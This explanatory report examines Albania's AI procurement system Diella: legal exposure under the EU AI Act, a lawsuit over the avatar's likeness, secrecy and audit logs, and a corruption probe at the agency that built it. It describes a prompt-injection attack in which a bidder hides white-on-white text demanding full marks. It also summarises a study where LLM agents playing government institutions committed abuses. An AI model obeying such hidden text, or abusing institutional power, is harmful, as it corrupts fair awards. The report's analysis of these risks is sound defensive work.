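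Timing may matter most. A complaint that freezes a tender keeps the contract available during the review, but a firm that wins its case after the buyer has signed with a competitor may receive only money. If software lifted a freeze by mistake, the complaining firm could lose the contract before anyone had read its complaint. Requiring an official to approve every unfreezing would remove this danger but add some delay. It would also make the complaints system consistent with the government's statement that Diella decides nothing by itself.

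### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will bind Albania only if it joins the EU. European Western Balkans reports that a European Commission spokesperson, in correspondence with the Albanian fact-checking outlet Faktoje, has already encouraged the country to comply. DW reports that the Act classifies systems like Diella as high-risk and requires a human decision-maker to sign off on every algorithm that influences public administration.

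That goes further than the Act. Apart from AI in certain regulated products, the Act classes as high-risk only the uses listed in its Annex III, which do not include public procurement. Brojka suggests that a tender system might fall under the entry on access to essential public and private services. But that entry covers matters such as a person's eligibility for welfare benefits or credit, and most bidders for public contracts are companies. A system that only compares companies could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

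Even a system with a listed use may be exempt. Brojka sets out four such situations: the AI performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work that a person then reviews. Checking certificates against a register looks like a narrow procedural task, and drafting terms of reference looks like preparation. Scoring bids would be much harder to exempt, because the exemption is meant for systems that do not materially influence the outcome. A score that officials almost always accept does influence it, regardless of the score's formal status.

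For high-risk systems, the Act requires oversight by people who understand the system's limits and the danger of relying on it too much. It also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. If the tender system falls outside this category, bidders will depend mainly on procurement law for such protection.

The Act's rules for the uses in Annex III were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Albania hopes to join the EU in 2030, after either date. Until it joins, it can use AI in tenders without meeting these requirements, unless it adopts them early. Brojka recommends that Albania pass a law aligned with the Act, and that it adopt its national AI strategy before using AI in procurement.

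### Anila Bisha's lawsuit

Anila Bisha, the Albanian actor who provided the avatar's face and voice, has gone to court over harm she attributes to Diella. According to her court filing, she signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed her face and voice to be used for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She learned of the avatar's new role as minister when she watched Rama present his cabinet on television. Strangers now address her as "Minister Diella", and she told Shehu that she had worried about what the avatar would say in parliament.

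Her lawyer, Aranit Roshi, says the contract covered one purpose and no other product. Elton Peppo, a law professor at the University of Tirana, sees the case mainly as a data protection matter, because a face and a voice are personal data and any use beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach. The government says the claim has no basis.

In her lawsuit, Bisha seeks €1 million in moral damages from Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the private company involved in producing the avatar. The suit shows that a claimant can find someone to sue even though Diella has no legal personality, but also that many parties may have to argue over who was at fault. Her case is simpler than a dispute over a tender would be, because people chose to reuse her likeness and no software error contributed to the harm. A losing bidder might have to separate a supplier's error from AKSHI's instructions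 and an official's careless approval.

Bisha also asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her face and voice until it rules on the claim, and the court scheduled a hearing on that request for 23 February 2026. The government was still using the Diella avatar that November, when it introduced the new model of centralised procurement.

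## Whether the system can be inspected, manipulated or hacked

A losing bidder who blames the software has to find out what the software did. Outsiders cannot yet do this with Diella, partly because AKSHI keeps most of the details secret. A large language model is also hard to interpret even with full access, because it computes each answer from billions of numbers that nobody set by hand. The government could end the secrecy by publishing documents, but the model would still be hard to interpret. With good records, however, an outsider can check a tender without understanding the model.

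### What AKSHI keeps secret

After Rama presented Diella as a minister, the government gave no details of its training data, its code or the people supervising it, DW reported. Besmir Semanaj, who has worked in information technology for 17 years, told DW that "the real issue is transparency", since outsiders don't know what data Diella relies on or who maintains it. Georg Neumann of the Open Contracting Partnership, which helps governments improve procurement, also told Pillay there was "very little transparency". The organisation's director, Gavin Hayman, credited Albania with good procurement reforms over the previous year, but said it remained to be seen whether the government would explain its work well enough to earn trust. Six months into Diella's term, Anliker wrote in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung that the data, the supervisors and the decision criteria were still unknown.

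AKSHI cites national security and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to Transitions. Those are good reasons to withhold passwords, network plans and known weaknesses, but not the rules for judging a bid, because a buyer has to tell firms the award criteria anyway. A better argument for some secrecy is that a firm could write its bid to exploit the software's exact instructions if it knew them. AKSHI could show the instructions to auditors immediately and publish them after the tender closes.

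A public demonstration cannot replace this kind of access. In March 2023 Romania introduced Ion, an "AI councilor" meant to summarise citizens' wishes, and the prime minister held a live conversation with it. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* reports that the conversation later turned out to have been staged.

Albania's data protection law will require a formal assessment before the state deploys high-risk systems, but only from 2027. Silva Arapi, a Tirana-based expert on data protection and AI governance, told Transitions that the delay lets the state run such technology for years without the main tool for managing its risks. An assessment of how a system handles personal data would still cover only some of the risks in a tender.

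### What a log would need to contain

AKSHI's AI director, Enio Kaso, answers the charge of secrecy by saying that the system logs everything. He told Pillay that the agency's one key objective was to make everything "as transparent and as explainable as possible". But AKSHI had not decided how citizens would review the explanations. By August 2026, when IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) repeated the government's promise that Diella's decisions would be auditable, the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

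A log that records only who used the system and when would be of little use to a losing firm. For the school heating tender, a useful log would include:

- the exact documents the software read, and what each public register contained at that moment;
- AKSHI's instructions to the model, with the model's version and settings;
- everything the model produced, including drafts that officials discarded;
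- every change an official made, with a name, a time and a reason.

Firm A could then see whether the €2 million turnover threshold came from an old tender, from the software or from an official who raised it afterwards. It could ask why a school boiler requires such a large supplier without knowing how the model works internally.

Auditors could also swap the names of firms A and C in otherwise identical bids and see whether the scores change. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so auditors would have to repeat the test many times to separate bias from chance. They would also need the version of the model that handled the tender. Because the model belongs to a foreign company, AKSHI would have to make sure this version stayed available for as long as a firm could appeal.

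Bidders, auditors and the public need different levels of access. A losing bidder needs the full reasoning on its own bid and enough of the winner's file to compare them. The Public Procurement Commission, state auditors and SPAK need everything, including trade secrets. The public could see everything except trade secrets after the award. AKSHI should not hold the only copy of the log, since an administrator who can change the system may also be able to change its log. If the software sent each entry to an outside body as it was made, any entry later altered at AKSHI would not match the outside copy.

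### The argument that secrecy helps corrupt officials

Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making, thinks Diella could make corruption easier. Officials who collude with a bidder take a risk, because somebody has to pick the favoured firm and may have to justify the choice. If a system that nobody can audit picks the winner, much of that risk disappears. The government could alter the code, or add training examples that favour certain bidders, "without leaving a trace".

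He was writing two weeks after the announcement and assumed Diella would probably help choose winning bids. The four tasks AKSHI planned for Diella did not include this, although Rama later spoke of Diella overseeing how officials evaluate bids. The argument also applies to drafting, because software that routinely proposed high turnover thresholds would favour large firms before anyone bid.

If an outside body holds the log, altered instructions would appear in it, so the phrase "without leaving a trace" is too strong in that case. Poisoned training data would be harder to detect, because each added example might look ordinary and the model might behave normally except when a tender mentions a particular product. The argument is therefore mainly against secrecy, but better records would not remove all of the danger.

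### How someone could influence the output

Erjon Curraj, an expert in digital transformation and cybersecurity, told Arab News that Diella depends entirely on its data and on the reliability of the models behind it (*Experts question Albania's AI-generated minister*, 2025). With poor data, it "might misinterpret documents, wrongly flag a supplier, or miss signs of collusion". Curraj was describing accidental errors, but anyone who controls the data or the model could cause the same errors on purpose.

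Insiders could manipulate the system most easily because they wouldn't need to retrain the model. Someone at AKSHI or a supplier could add a sentence telling it to give more weight to a bidder's financial strength. This would help a well-funded firm they favoured and look like ordinary caution. They could also disconnect a register showing that two competing bidders have the same owner. The political scientist Lutfi Dervishi was warning about this kind of filtering when he told Arab News that Diella could "legitimize old corruption with new software".

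Data from past tenders can distort the output even if nobody tampers with the system. Besides the bias towards certain firms that Brojka warned of, a model could learn inflated prices. If an agency has paid about twice the market price for servers for years, software trained on its contracts may propose a price ceiling at that level. Comparing the proposal with prices paid abroad would expose the problem, but comparing it with more Albanian contracts of the same kind would not.

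Bidders can try to influence the model through the documents they submit. A language model receives its instructions and the bid as text, and it can treat part of the bid as an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, Firm B could add a line in white letters on a white page saying that its offer meets every requirement and deserves full marks. The software would read the line, but an official wouldn't see it. AKSHI could guard against hidden text by comparing each page as it appears on screen with the text stored in the file. Persuasive writing is harder to guard against, and it might earn a higher score for boilers that are no better than a competitor's.

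The risk of manipulation depends on the task. *Diella's creators accused of corruption, Rama refuses to talk about Balluku's arrest*, a January 2026 New York Times article by Jakes, reported that Diella would soon summarise bids to help assess which firm was best qualified. That would expose it directly to text written by bidders. Checking a tax certificate against the tax authority's register is much safer, because the bidder does not write the register.

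### Rule-breaking in simulated governments

Language models can also break rules without anyone tampering with them. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) gave AI agents the roles of institutions such as a treasury or a parliament, each with its own powers and limits. The agents took turns, and a separate program worked out the results of their actions. The simulations used three invented systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which differed in how they concentrated power and organised oversight. Another language model then read 28,112 transcript segments and marked abuses. A run counted as a failure if it contained at least one abuse above a set level of severity and confidence.

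OpenAI's GPT-5 mini failed in 30% of runs under the socialist template, 75% under the federal one and 87.5% under the communist one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in 10% of runs under the socialist template, 80% under the federal one and 40% under the communist one. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, failed every time under all three. S P and Kumaraguru credit the socialist template's better results to shared authority and collective oversight, and conclude that the structure of a government usually mattered more than the choice of model. Simple safeguards helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe abuses.

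These percentages are rough. Most are multiples of ten, which suggests about ten runs per setting. The models are no longer the newest, and the agents had far more freedom than Diella would have if it only drafted documents for an official to approve. The experiment is more relevant to Rama's stated goal of procurement done entirely with AI. If its main result holds outside the simulation, external supervision of AKSHI would matter more than which company's model it buys.

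The study also offers some evidence on how well a language model judges documents. On a sample of 200 segments, the model that marked abuses agreed substantially with human reviewers, though it flagged slightly too few abuses. This result is encouraging for tasks with a written scoring guide. But the agents in the study could not win a contract by fooling the model, whereas bidders could.

### Cyberattacks and Microsoft's cloud

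Outsiders might also hack the system. In July 2022 a cyberattack that Albania blamed on Iran knocked out government websites and online services, including e-Albania, and Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran that September. According to Transitions, the National Cyber Security Authority recorded 16 incidents in 2019, 42 in 2023 and 46 in 2025, and digital infrastructure, energy and transport were the worst affected. Some of the increase may come from better reporting, and the count doesn't show how serious each incident was.

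An outage would delay tenders, but an undetected intrusion could do more harm. Someone who read the sealed bids for the heating system could tell a competitor to bid slightly less than firm A's €780,000. Rama also plans a virtual file for each business, which could let an intruder reach records from many registers in a single break-in.

Diella runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, not on the government's own servers, the prime minister's office confirmed to Transitions. Arapi sees clear advantages in this, including advanced encryption, round-the-clock monitoring and a resilience that public administrations often could not match "without massive investment". The drawbacks she lists are dependence on a foreign company, possible foreign access to the data, cross-border transfers, and long-term payments that leave the country. The EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) considers Albania's AI minister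 a security concern for the EU as well.

Azure is probably a sensible defence against outside attackers, given the 2022 cyberattacks. It protects much less against an AKSHI administrator who logs in with a valid password and changes Diella's instructions. Preventing that depends mostly on the integrity of AKSHI's staff.

### The criminal investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 SPAK took action against eight people suspected of rigging AKSHI's tenders. It put the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest, as Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported. Prosecutors believe two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiri, led the group. Both initially evaded arrest. The other suspects were a senior Tirana police officer and three businessmen accused of helping through false invoices and sham bids. No court has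 ruled on whether any of them is guilty.

The Albanian Mechanism's blog post *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, which is highly critical of Rama, quotes at length from the prosecutors' file. According to the file, the group controlled AKSHI's tenders from the terms of reference and eligibility criteria to the choice of winner. AKSHI allegedly declared some contracts "classified" to disqualify firms without security clearance. It also allegedly inflated the price ceilings, and the post quotes Agasi as saying, "The project is 2 million, we'll make it 4." The surplus then left the winning companies through false invoices, reportedly including €10 million paid to a food importer.

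Diella is meant to help with most of these stages. If the allegations are true, AKSHI's past tenders would be poor training data. The alleged misuse of security classifications also gives outsiders a reason to question AKSHI when it cites security to withhold details about Diella.

Prosecutors say the group used violence against firms that complained. They suspect that it had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him drop his appeals. IntelliNews, summarising an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), reports that more than a dozen AKSHI tenders were involved, while The Albanian Mechanism describes a list of seven. In the blog's account, one kidnapper wore the uniform of the National Bureau of Investigation. The victim had his company withdraw its complaints, and a member of the procurement commission working with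 the group confirmed the withdrawal in the electronic system. A log would have recorded the withdrawal accurately but not the coercion behind it.

In August 2026, OCCRP reported prosecutors' claims that officials received kickbacks in cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles, bank accounts and cash. The assets include villas, flats and a luxury yacht, according to BalkanWeb's *Exclusively ordered the kidnapping of rivals and threatened them with a target*. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. OCCRP also reported that prosecutors had charged the director, her deputy and two technology company owners but had not indicted anyone.

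The case has moved slowly since then. Beqiri had been arrested in France by the end of July 2026. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported that Agasi's arrest in August brought renewed attention to the case. Karçanaj, by then the agency's former director, was no longer under house arrest but had to report to prosecutors, according to Gazeta Jon's *Dosja e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* (2026). In September she and other suspects asked the High Court to release their assets, and in October SPAK questioned her for more than three hours. Albanian media had reported no indictment in the AKSHI case by late November.

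### Whether the case discredits Diella

Critics conclude that the people who built Diella cannot be trusted with tenders. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. The Tirana Times opinion article *A Structured Criminal Group Inside a National Security Institution* (2025) adds that no oversight body except SPAK seems to have noticed or stopped the criminal group it describes. Jakes reports a more specific worry, that someone could program Diella to ignore certain evidence of corruption.

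Andi Hoxhaj of King's College London told Jakes that he understands the scepticism but sees the exposure as a good sign. He said the government has not interfered with the investigation and nobody hid the case. SPAK's other work supports his view. Former deputy prime minister Belinda Balluku is to stand trial for corruption and money laundering in a case involving €400 million in public contracts, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026). She has denied wrongdoing.

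Rama has been more ambivalent about the prosecutors. He told Jakes that he was proud of their work but that their investigations had contributed to Albania's high rate of pre-trial detention. Their contribution appears to have been tiny. According to figures Jakes cites, only about 14 of the roughly 2,800 people detained before trial in 2024 were held in corruption cases.

Hoxhaj and the critics can both be right, because Hoxhaj's evidence is about SPAK and theirs is about AKSHI. Nothing published so far shows that anyone tampered with Diella, and AKSHI has since changed its director. But even if SPAK's prosecutors are honest, that does not make AKSHI's software safe, particularly if AKSHI alone controls the instructions and the log.

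The investigation partly tests Kayser-Bril's argument. According to The Albanian Mechanism, the prosecutors' evidence includes videos Agasi recorded of meetings in his office with Karçanaj and Beqiri. Rigging tenders by hand allegedly required meetings, threats and a cooperative member of the procurement commission, which created witnesses or records. Rigging them through the AI might require only one administrator to change a line of its instructions. The bribe would still have to reach somebody, so prosecutors could trace the payment even if they could not interpret the model.
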